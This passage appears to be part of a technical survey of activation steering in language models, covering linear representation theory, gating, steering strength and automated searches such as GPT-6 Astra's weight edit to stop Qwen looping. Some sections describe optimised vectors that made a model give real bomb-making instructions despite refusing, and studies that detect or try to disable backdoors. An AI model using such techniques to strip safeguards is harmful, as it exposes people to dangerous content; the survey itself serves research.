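This evaluation measures behaviour and loss of ability together as the strength increases, so it comes closer than AxBench to showing which method changes behaviour most for the same loss of ability. It also tests whether a method works on requests outside the training data, which the average user of a steering method needs. The same technique partly reversed sycophancy that a model had picked up while being fine-tuned for another task, and kept most of what the model had learned about that task.

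In preliminary experiments, Fierro and Roger also tested a form of monitoring. They compared the weight changes from a fine-tuning run with a direction for "evil" behaviour, and the similarity gave some indication that training was making the model misaligned. This kind of detector examines the model once, during or after training, so it gives an operator no information about a particular answer.

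Weight steering needs two training runs and affects every token unless someone swaps the weights back, whereas a gate can turn a vector on or off for each request. Weight steering also changes far more parameters than a single vector contains, which may be why it generalizes better. Having more parameters doesn't guarantee this, though, since LoRA did much worse than a single trained vector in the two Gemma 3 models.

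## Theory of why adding a vector works and when it fails

AxBench shows that linear probes detect concepts well but steer poorly, without explaining why. Most explanations of steering start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The hypothesis explains well why subtracting one average activation from another can produce a useful vector. But some effective steering vectors don't behave as it predicts, and a successful vector may work quite differently from the model's own activations.

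### Two claims about linearity

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) splits the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that features combine by addition. The activation for feedback in an informal style would be the sum of a vector for feedback and a vector for informal style. The second is that a feature's intensity is its length along a direction. If a text is probably about Monday but could be about another day, the model adds a shorter Monday vector. Together, the claims give

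h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …

where each f is the direction of a feature and each x is its intensity. Adding αf₁ then raises the first intensity by α and leaves the others alone.

The first claim also explains why steering vectors need a subtraction. The 2023 forum post *understanding counterbalancing subtractions* uses the example of a set of stories about sport. Their average activation is sport + stories + centre, where the centre is whatever all activations share. Stories on mixed subjects average to stories + centre, so subtracting their average from that of the sport stories leaves only sport.

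Much of the evidence that models represent concepts as directions comes from probes that read concepts from activations, and from vectors that change behaviour when added to activations. The effect of steering can also be close to linear in its strength. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a concept's log-probability rises linearly as steering gets stronger. These results show that models contain a lot of linear structure, but not that every concept has a direction.

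Even if every concept had its own direction, there would be too many for all of them to be at right angles to each other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles. If they are spaced 60° apart, a push of 1 along the first also moves the activation by 0.5 along the second and −0.5 along the third. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but Anthropic has found 13 million features with a single sparse autoencoder. Some side effects of steering with a single fixed vector may therefore be unavoidable.

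### What later layers do to an added vector

An added vector stays in the residual stream, but its effect on later layers is hard to predict. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that these layers respond to it non-linearly, mostly because of their MLPs and a normalisation step that rescales activations.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traced one failure to normalisation. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained steering vectors worked worse at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. Inserting a vector just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25 largely restored performance.

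The final conversion to token probabilities is much simpler. The model gives each token y a score h·γ, where γ is that token's output vector, so adding αv to h changes the score by α(v·γ). If v·γ is 1 larger for "good" than for "bad", each unit increase in the strength α multiplies the odds of "good" over "bad" by about 2.7.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that a vector added at layer 10 will follow such a simple rule. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* suggests that training may favour functions in which additions carry through, because the residual stream makes them easy to learn. That would explain why steering often works, but researchers still have to test each case.

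### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the average activation with the behaviour differs from the average without it by (1, 1). Within each group, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The group means are then half a standard deviation apart in the first coordinate and two standard deviations apart in the second, so a detector should rely mostly on the second.

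The best linear classifier divides each difference by the noise variance:

w = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)

The mean difference weights both coordinates equally and picks up much more noise. The table compares the two directions as detectors and as steering vectors, for a push of length 4.

| Direction | AUROC | Change in first coordinate | Change in second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, (0.25, 4) | 0.93 | 0.25 | 3.99 |
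| Mean difference, (1, 1) | 0.75 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The better detector steers far worse if later layers read only the first coordinate, but steers better if they read only the second, so the example shows that a better detector can steer worse, not that it always does. Neither the classifier nor the subtraction uses information about what later layers read, which may be why vectors trained on the model's output did better than both in AxBench.

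Principal component analysis (PCA) has a different weakness, because it picks the direction of greatest variance. Here that is almost exactly the first coordinate, where the noise is largest. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that PCA directions fail when activations vary mostly at right angles to the steering vector.

Another objection to steering with a probe's weights is mathematical. A mean difference is a difference between activations, whereas a probe's weights are a rule for scoring activations. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation in the example would change the mean difference from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The best classifier would change from (0.25, 4) to (0.125, 4), because halving the first weight keeps the scores the same. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding probe weights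 to an activation a type mismatch.

Their alternative, dual steering, applies to the activation that directly determines the token probabilities. They first convert this activation into φ(h), the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. They add the probe's weights there and then find the activation that gives the new average:

φ(new h) = φ(h) + tw

Here t sets the strength. Park and colleagues prove that any activation that reaches a given probe score with the least possible change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, has this form. If the concept is also independent of everything else in the prediction, the method minimises side effects. For example, steering from male to female after "He is my" should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

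One test of dual steering used Gemma 3 4B, a prompt ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and a probe for third-person verbs. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Adding the probe's weights directly also shifted probability to the target verbs, but in the process it gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to".

The proof assumes a good probe and covers only activations that feed directly into a probability calculation, while most steering happens in the middle layers. It also doesn't extend to mean differences, even though they are the right type of vector. Steering with a mean difference can reduce the measured change partly by making both "father" and "mother" less likely.

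An intervention can also use one direction to measure the activation and another to change it, so a direction that steers poorly can still be useful for setting how strongly to push along a better one. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) analysed a weight edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote to improve a small Qwen model's mathematics. The edit has the same effect as pushing activations along a fixed direction v, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. Keeping v and training a separate "sensing vector" to set the strength improved the results further.

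### One vector for four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested both claims with vectors trained by gradient optimisation. The first experiment trained a single direction to steer a language model towards four tasks, such as writing in a negative tone, each at a different strength. If strength only set the intensity of a feature, increasing it would produce more of the same behaviour, not a different one.

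In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task. Their sum steers towards an unrelated third task. If features always combined by addition, the sum would have produced a mixture of the first two tasks.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. The optimiser can adjust every entry freely, so it may have found odd combinations that the model never produces itself. Hewitt replies that averaged activations and sparse autoencoder directions are no more natural. Hewitt adds that the mean of many high-dimensional activations is also strange, and that optimised vectors steer better. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness precisely, and accepts that a good definition may exist.

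The reply is convincing for anyone using steering. People will use optimised vectors because they are among the best available, and those users cannot assume that doubling the strength doubles the effect or that two vectors will work together. The objection has more force as a point about how models normally represent concepts. Subramani and colleagues had already optimised vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce whole sentences, but few people would conclude that GPT-2 has a natural direction for each sentence. Hewitt's experiments show that some vectors behave nonlinearly, but not that mean-difference vectors often do. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear and objects mainly to assuming that linearity holds in general.

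Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts, made with four standard methods, into sparse autoencoder features. If a vector for apple trees encodes that concept, the matching feature should be among its largest components. Across the four methods and five layers of a small Gemma 2 model, the matching feature was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. This is evidence against a simple match between vectors and concepts, but some of the failures could come from the autoencoder's features or labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen found to be a problem in AxBench.

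### Does steering recreate a natural activation?

A vector that makes a model translate into Spanish could work by putting the model into the state it is normally in when it translates, or it could just push later layers towards Spanish words. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes experiments designed to distinguish these two explanations.

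The researchers began with a task whose rules they knew exactly. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they changed the activation to encode the opposite value and left the written token as it was. If the activation serves as the model's state, the model should apply the next move to the changed bit.

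It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in unrelated directions. Changing the next move changed the result as the rules predict, so the edit had not just supplied a fixed answer. The edit was a mean difference restricted to 16 directions. Adding a vector can therefore change the state a model computes from.

Function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples, seem to work differently. In the first version of the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases. But the change it made was more than twice as large as the state edit and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with it. At most 13.4% of the change's squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the state.

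Shih and colleagues then tested two ordinary tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. For each task, they wrote prompts with correct examples and prompts with the same answers shuffled among the examples. They tried to make the model answer a shuffled prompt correctly by changing the activation of the prompt's last token. The effects in the table are scaled so that copying that token's activations from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and all later ones, has an effect of 1.

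| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At their usual strength, the function vectors were 77 times as large as the typical distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. They worked, but not by recreating the activation that the correct prompt produces at the layer where they were added.

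Copying the natural activation may have failed because attention in later layers keeps bringing in information from the shuffled examples. A much larger vector could outweigh that information. This explanation would fit another of the team's results. When they subtracted the vector again a few layers later, its task-specific effect disappeared, so the vector had not quickly produced a state that lasted without it.

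The vector's direction mattered in Llama, where four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, three such vectors, including a function vector for another task, did slightly better than the intended one, with effects of 0.612 to 0.665. A random vector had an effect of 0.175.

The researchers tested one task and one layer in each model and chose settings where steering worked well. A natural task state could also be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case changing one activation would miss it. Still, the experiments show that producing the intended answer does not prove that a vector carries the model's own representation of the task.

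### Success through unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even interchange interventions, in which the researcher predicts the result of every swap, can succeed for the wrong reason.

In a hypothetical model, one coordinate is −1 when the subject of a sentence is male and +1 when it is female, and later layers ignore this coordinate. A second coordinate controls the verb, which is singular when the value is negative and plural when it is positive. The activation is (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". Replacing the component of the man's activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the woman's adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural.

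The diagonal combines a direction that only separates the inputs with one that only changes the output, so the swap makes the model falsely appear to use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create one if the first direction separates the inputs well enough and the second direction reliably controls the output.

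Sutter and colleagues then found parasite features in real models. In Pythia 1B, they trained an intervention that made verbs depend on the gender of the subject, although English has no such rule. A more worrying case was two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where other researchers had suggested that the model stores whether to carry a one. Replacing that information in "27 and 64" with its value from "18 and 11", which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found an intervention that did this, but removing the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model hardly needs those dimensions, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

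Finding these features required slightly more flexible maps, because the rotations researchers usually use worked less well. Sutter and colleagues suspect that linear probes could have a similar problem but did not test this.

This weakens an argument behind representation engineering, that the model must rely on any direction that both detects and steers a concept. Such a direction could be a mixture of two unrelated ones. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to change the output, but it makes the intervention's other effects harder to predict.

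### Strength and the range of normal activations

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied the effect of strength in a simplified model that converts an activation directly into token scores. If it has learned its training data perfectly, adding a mean-difference vector at strength α changes the probability of a token z to

new p(z) ∝ p(z) × e^(αM(z))

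where M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts with the concept minus the average in contexts without it. Suppose three tokens start at 90%, 9% and 1%, with M equal to 0, 1 and 2. They could be "the", "bride" and "wedding".

| Strength | "the" | "bride" | "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. For example, "bride" becomes more likely at first and then gives way to "wedding". They also prove that tokens unrelated to the concept peak before related ones. Steering is useful at intermediate strengths, where the concept is common but the model's wording can still vary. At higher strengths, one or a few tokens have almost all the probability, which may be why strong steering often produces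 repetition. The peaks also depend on the prompt, so the same strength can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

The proof assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept, which is unrealistic, but experiments on eleven language models supported its predictions. In real transformers, strong steering also creates activations that later layers did not receive in training. Normalisation makes this worse. For example, adding 100 to the first coordinate of (3, 4) and (−3, 4) gives (103, 4) and (97, 4), and scaling these to length 1 makes both roughly (1, 0.04). The next layer then receives nearly the same input in both cases, so much of the model's information about the text is lost. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which strong steering sometimes did as much damage as halving the model's pretraining compute.

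A vector can also push activations outside their normal range without being especially long. For example, some models represent the days of the week in a ring. A straight line from one side of the ring to the other passes through the middle, which doesn't correspond to any day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports that following the shape of the representation instead gives a smooth change from one behaviour to the other.

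### Fixed vectors and gates

One remedy is to make the added vector's length a fixed fraction of the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this because the same absolute strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. This scaling makes strengths easier to compare between layers and models, but it doesn't account for the direction in which an activation already differs from the average.

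For each token, *In-Distribution Steering* calculates the greatest steering strength that keeps the activation within the normal range for the target behaviour. It measures the activation's distance from the target average, giving more weight to directions in which activations normally vary little, and sets the limit at the distance within which 95% of the examples fall.

In the two-coordinate example, let the target average be (1, 1). The squared distance is then

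d² = (h₁ − 1)²/4 + (h₂ − 1)²/0.25

and the limit on d is about 2.45. An activation at (0, 0) can take up to 2.19 times the mean difference. One at (0, 1), which already has a typical second coordinate, can take only 1.22 times. A fixed strength of 2 would suit the first and push the second well out of range.

In tests on six models and seven datasets, this method had a higher average steering score than CAA with fixed strengths on every model, and beat the gated method MERA on five. But it made two Qwen models clearly worse on MMLU exam questions, where an activation can look normal and still lead to a wrong answer.

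The limit could also block steering that works. The function vectors tested by Shih and colleagues had almost no effect when they were the size of the natural difference between prompts. The two results are compatible because that difference is not the same as the full range of normal activations. Still, they show that a steering vector small enough to look natural may be too small to change the output.

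A classifier used as a gate can leave an activation alone when no change is needed, but when it does apply a fixed vector, that vector can still push the activation too far. In-Distribution Steering limits the size of the push, but it pushes every activation up to that limit, including those that already show the behaviour. Combining the two would use the classifier to determine whether to steer and the distance calculation to set how far.

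A gate's reliability can also depend on whether it reads activations before or after steering. CAST reads the prompt before it steers, but the later probes in DSAS read activations that earlier steering has already changed. If that steering moves activations far outside the range the probes were trained on, the probes' scores may no longer reliably indicate whether the text needs steering.

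## Automating the search for interventions

To make a steering vector by hand, someone writes texts that differ in the target behaviour, decides which activations to average, picks a layer and a strength, and reads the steered answers to see whether the vector worked. In 2023, researchers did most of this themselves. Since then, language models have taken over much of the writing and judging, and searches or trained networks make many of the choices. In November 2026, researchers reported that one language model had carried out nearly the whole process on another.

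### Writing the examples

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 datasets of test questions. For many traits, one model generated statements that a person with the trait would agree or disagree with, and a second model filtered out the doubtful ones. Human raters agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Tan and colleagues later found that steering was unreliable on some datasets, most of which came from this collection, so accurate labels are not enough to produce a reliable vector.

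The examples are also cheap. Those in AxBench cost under $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent and the examples for 500 concepts cost less than five dollars.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that needs only a trait's name and a short description. A language model writes system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, questions likely to reveal it, and a scoring guide. The model to be steered answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A judge model then scores the answers, and the pipeline discards any that don't follow their system prompt. The persona vector is the mean-difference vector for the remaining answers.

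The automated pipeline lets a person supply a description of a trait instead of hundreds of contrast pairs. Chen and colleagues used it to make vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which they then used to steer models and to monitor changes in the models' character. Subtracting a vector reduced the trait but could also lower MMLU scores.

### Choosing which activations to average

Once a pipeline has its examples, it still needs a rule for choosing which tokens to read. *Where Steering Signals Come From* compared several such rules while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The experiments covered 20 target behaviors, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, using emojis or refusing, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

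The source text was a prompt asking for the behaviour, the same prompt with an answer that showed it, or the answer alone. The researchers read the activation at the last token or averaged it over all tokens. A steered answer counted as a success if a judge model rated it as showing the behaviour and still readable. The table gives the average success rates.

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
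|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Answers full of emojis were a poor source for a vector that makes a model use emojis. The researchers' explanation is that the best activations come from the moment just before the behaviour, when the model is preparing to produce it. To test this, they wrote prompts that stopped partway through an answer. For the concept "dog", the text might end with "Mornings feel easier when I see my". Prompts that combined an unfinished answer with an instruction and three finished examples gave the best results in all three models.

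The last token of such a text also contains information about the question and about ordinary ways to continue. The researchers therefore subtract the activation from a matching text that has the same question and unfinished answer but not the material that points to the target:

v = average of [h with the target material − h without it]

They call this tail subtraction, and report that it steered better than ordinary contrasting examples.

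Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion for a small set of traits, and they average over the tokens of the answer. Their answers follow a prompt that asks for the trait, so they differ from the answers without prompts in the table. In the Qwen model, averaging over the prompt and answer narrowly beat using the last token of the prompt, 0.527 to 0.506. CAA also fits the explanation, because it reads the activation before the model has justified its answer.

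All these success rates are for the best combination of layers and strength that the search found. They show how well each source can work after tuning, not how well it would work with settings chosen in advance.

### Choosing the layer, vector and feature

Trying every layer and strength is easy to automate but can take a lot of compute. Theory can narrow the search. Adila and colleagues worked out when a small change to activations can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, and their analysis supports intervening on the output of a whole layer rather than on a component inside it.

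HyperSteer, introduced by Sun and colleagues in 2025, removes the need to construct a new vector for each behaviour. It trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, on thousands of behaviour descriptions. The hypernetwork takes a text description and information from the steered model's activations, and outputs a steering vector. Sun and colleagues found that HyperSteer beat earlier steering methods even on descriptions it had not seen in training, and did about as well as prompting. The same description could instead be put in the prompt, which needs no second network.

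A trained network can also choose a new direction at every token. In Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, a small network called the policy reads the activation h and picks one feature from a sparse autoencoder, whose direction d is then added:

h → h + c·d

The strength c is based on the size of activations on training questions the model answered correctly. The policy learns by trial and error. On multiple-choice questions, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To stop it from choosing the same few features every time, the researchers limit it to a short list of features at the start of each answer and add others as they become active in the text.

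The policy is a classifier in that it assigns each activation to one of thousands of features. It also leaves a record of which feature it increased at each token, which could help someone find where an answer went wrong. The researchers compared it with simpler ways to choose a feature in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The BBQ questions here are those with too little information for a definite answer. HarmBench tests whether a model resists harmful requests.

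| Choice of feature | BBQ | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.17% | 41.46% |
| Random | 58.36% | 45.35% |
| Most active | 59.94% | 48.03% |
| Trained policy | 65.86% | 49.12% |

Only the policy helped on BBQ. On HarmBench, always increasing the most active feature gave most of the policy's improvement without any training, and the unsteered score varied widely between runs. Steering several layers at once raised the HarmBench score to 87.14%, but the researchers could no longer attribute each effect to a single feature.

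Most of the improvement on MMLU came from the format of the answers. Restricting the model to the letters A to D raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%, and using the policy raised it to 55.55%. The policy's choice of features therefore added only 0.36 percentage points, even though it required training a network with reinforcement learning.

### Searching without a named behaviour

All these methods need someone to say what behaviour they want. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for vectors that have a large effect of any kind. They add a vector v at an early layer and use gradient optimisation to maximise the change it causes at a later one. In simplified form, the quantity is

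sum over tokens of ‖h_later with v − h_later without v‖^p, with the length of v fixed at R

A larger p concentrates the change on fewer tokens. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the researchers can also require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

A vector does nothing if its length R is too small and produces gibberish if R is too large. In most of the examples Mack tried, an intermediate R gave fluent text that differed from the model's usual answer. With random vectors of the same length, the model usually just rephrased that answer, which suggests that the optimised vectors point in directions that later layers use.

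In one experiment, they trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using a single prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. The post concentrates on four that did more: two made the model answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, and two made it give real instructions. Subtracting one of the last two made the model refuse harmless requests, such as how to tie shoelaces.

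A vector trained on one arithmetic problem made a smaller Qwen model work through its calculations step by step. The model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. The method found a useful ability without any examples of it, but a person still had to read the outputs to learn what each vector did.

The authors hoped to use the method to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Using a prompt without the trigger, they detected backdoors in a simple arithmetic task, but they report null results for subtler backdoors. Searching for interventions with large effects on later activations therefore may not find the behaviour an auditor is worried about.

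In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to turn off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to make probes for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction made from the trigger worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models.

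### GPT-6 Astra and the looping model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) automated nearly all of the search by asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra had a Python session containing Qwen's weights and could run Qwen up to 50 times on batches of problems or texts.

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. In this mode, it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the token limit. The model's documentation warns about this looping, and Astra's instructions mentioned it as a possible problem, so Astra only had to confirm it and find a way to fix it.

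The researchers published Astra's logs, from which Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the main steps:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that loops.
2. It ran the model on all eight and recorded the activation at every token in one layer.
3. It calculated the mean-difference vector v for looping and rescaled it to length 1.
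4. It edited the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 so that they would push activations away from v.
5. It tried different strengths and different sets of neurons on practice problems.

In the fourth step, Astra changed the fixed vector d that each neuron adds to the residual stream in varying amounts:

d → d − α(d·v)v

With α = 1, this removes the part of d that lies along v. With α = 6, it reverses that part and makes it five times as large, so a neuron that used to contribute 0.1 along v contributes −0.5. Astra measured the accuracy of each version on a fresh batch of problems:

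| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons in each layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The result with the random direction shows that the improvement depended on v, not just on disturbing the two layers. Astra kept the last version, which used the neurons that contributed most to v on looping text. It involves 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model.

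Astra found v in about 15 minutes but took about 8 hours to choose the neurons and the strength. This matches earlier experience with hand-made vectors, which are easy to make but much harder to apply at the right strength.

Takehi and colleagues then tested the edit on MATH-500 (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and IFEval (instructions whose results a program can check). The model could use up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

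| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers reaching the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The scores rose mainly because the model finished more answers. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% on MATH-500 with thinking turned off, its default. A user could therefore have obtained about the same score as the edited model by leaving that setting alone. Astra also edited Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and that model's MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

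The search was also less dependable than the best result suggests. When Astra could run the model 25 times, its edit raised the MATH-500 score to only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was lower than when it had 10 runs (39.9% against 49.0%). Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Takehi and colleagues made one attempt with each limit on the number of runs, so we don't know how much a second attempt with 50 runs would have differed.

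In another experiment, Astra tried to identify which of two models was sycophantic. It failed in all four attempts when it could see only the weights. It then got all three pairs right when it could also look at attention patterns on texts it chose. Maier notes, however, that guessing would get all three right one time in eight. So there is much less evidence that Astra can recognise an unknown trait than that it can fix a known fault.

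### The edit as activation steering

Takehi and colleagues called Astra's approach weight-space programming and presented it as a new way to optimise models. honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that Astra had repaired Qwen by writing programs and running the model rather than by looking at raw weights, unlike in some of the other experiments in the same post.

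Zhi Wang, who posts as ZhiW, and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, showed that the edit is a form of activation steering. Let m be the combined output of the neurons that Astra edited. Since the edit changes every neuron's vector by the same rule, it changes their sum in the same way:

m → m − 6(m·v)v

The MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the immediate effect on the activation h is

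h → h − 6(m·v)v

This is a steering vector v whose strength, −6(m·v), changes with the text. If m·v is 0.1, the edit adds −0.6v, and if m·v is zero, it adds nothing. The edited weights add the vector automatically, so no one has to add it while the model runs.

The edit behaves like a rather weak gate. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that m·v in layer 15 averaged 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on text that finished normally. The average push along v is therefore about −0.59 for looping text and −0.38 for normal text.

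In Astra's edit, the same numbers represent both how much each neuron used to contribute to looping and how much its activity now counts as a sign of looping. The best numbers for one job need not suit the other. This may be why Wang and colleagues' separately trained sensing vector, which sets only the strength, worked better than Astra's. In effect, they added a learned intervention classifier to a vector that Astra had found by subtraction.

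They also found that Astra's short invented texts produced a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers. An invented pair can contain the same reasoning with and without repetition, so subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes most other differences. Real answers that loop may also be longer than those that don't, or be about harder problems.

### Simpler searches for the same fix

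Barry replaced Astra's 8-hour search with linear programming, a standard way to find the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. If a is the list of neuron activations at one token, the intervention adds

(s·a)v

where s is the list of numbers to find. Barry labelled tokens from Qwen's answers as looping or productive and looked for the s with the smallest sum of absolute values that met two conditions:

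- s·a ≤ −δ for looping tokens, so that the push is large enough
- |s·a| ≤ ε for productive tokens, so that there is almost no push

No vector of strengths s satisfied the conditions for every token, so the program included a penalty for each violation. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in s sets most of them to zero, so the solution determines which neurons to change as well as how strongly. This is similar to training a sparse linear classifier to distinguish looping tokens from productive ones. Solving the program took about a minute on a graphics card.

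| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra | 130,188 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's v | 16,291 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, v from real answers | 16,271 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

For the last row, Barry needed no help from a language model. A simple program detected repetition in Qwen's answers, and Barry subtracted the average activations. Astra's invented texts gave scores about 4 percentage points higher on the two mathematics tests and slightly lower on IFEval. This advantage is smaller than the one Wang and colleagues describe, perhaps because training s compensates for some flaws in v. Barry reports that a plain steering vector could also work.

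Syed looked for a fix using gradients, which Astra was not allowed to use. The training examples were correct answers the unedited model gave with thinking off, rewritten as reasoning that ends. Syed found the weights with the largest gradients and trained only those. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0%. Training 1,398 weights on 50 examples for two minutes was enough to reach about 40%.

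Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%, but training 139,750 gave 43.4%. An edit the size of Astra's therefore doesn't need to target particular weights, so the small share of weights that Astra changed is less remarkable than it sounds.

Syed's edit also resembled a steering vector. Much of it changed what a few almost constant channels in the first three layers add to the residual stream, and changing the output of a constant channel adds the same vector at every token. To check this, Syed trained an edit using only four such channels, then tried to imitate it by adding three fixed vectors, one per layer, to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model scored 11.5% unedited, 42.7% with the edit and 45.8% with the vectors.

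With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored far lower than the gradient edit with 1,398 weights (6.7% versus 39.5%), but with the longer limit of 32,768 tokens it scored higher (52.1% versus 45.7%). Astra's edit let the model produce long reasoning. The model left about a third of its answers unfinished, but 76.8% of the answers it finished were right. With the gradient edit, the model finished 87.6% of its answers, but only 52.2% of those were right.

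Combining Astra's edit with a larger gradient edit at half strength gave 62.2% and used about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. The comparison between the two edits doesn't show that a strength that varies with the text is better than a constant one, because the edits also differ in their layers, directions and training data. It does show that ordinary training could find a large improvement that a language model's search had missed.

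### Attempts to repeat the result

*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) used the same kind of setup on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Syed's summary lists 16 editing attempts and reports that one edit to only 1,023 weights raised the MATH-500 score by 29.45 percentage points.

Going beyond the looping problem has been harder. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), researchers asked Astra to improve the published edit further on tests of spatial reasoning. Astra found a direction that separated the early stages of failed answers from the late stages, and reinforced that direction. The new version got 31 of 128 questions right on one test and 65 of 200 on another, compared with 34 and 69 for the published edit and 26 and 67 for a random change of the same size. In a second session, the chosen direction made correct answers less likely than a random one did, so Astra made no edit.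 Three experiments that the researchers designed from their own measurements also failed to improve on the published version.

Models have done better on narrow tasks with clear answers. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) asked several leading models to edit weaker ones, usually with sixteen examples of a task. In most cases, the editing models wrote a task vector into the weights, sometimes with a gate that turned it on only in the right context. Hendel and colleagues had extracted the same kind of vector from prompts in 2023.

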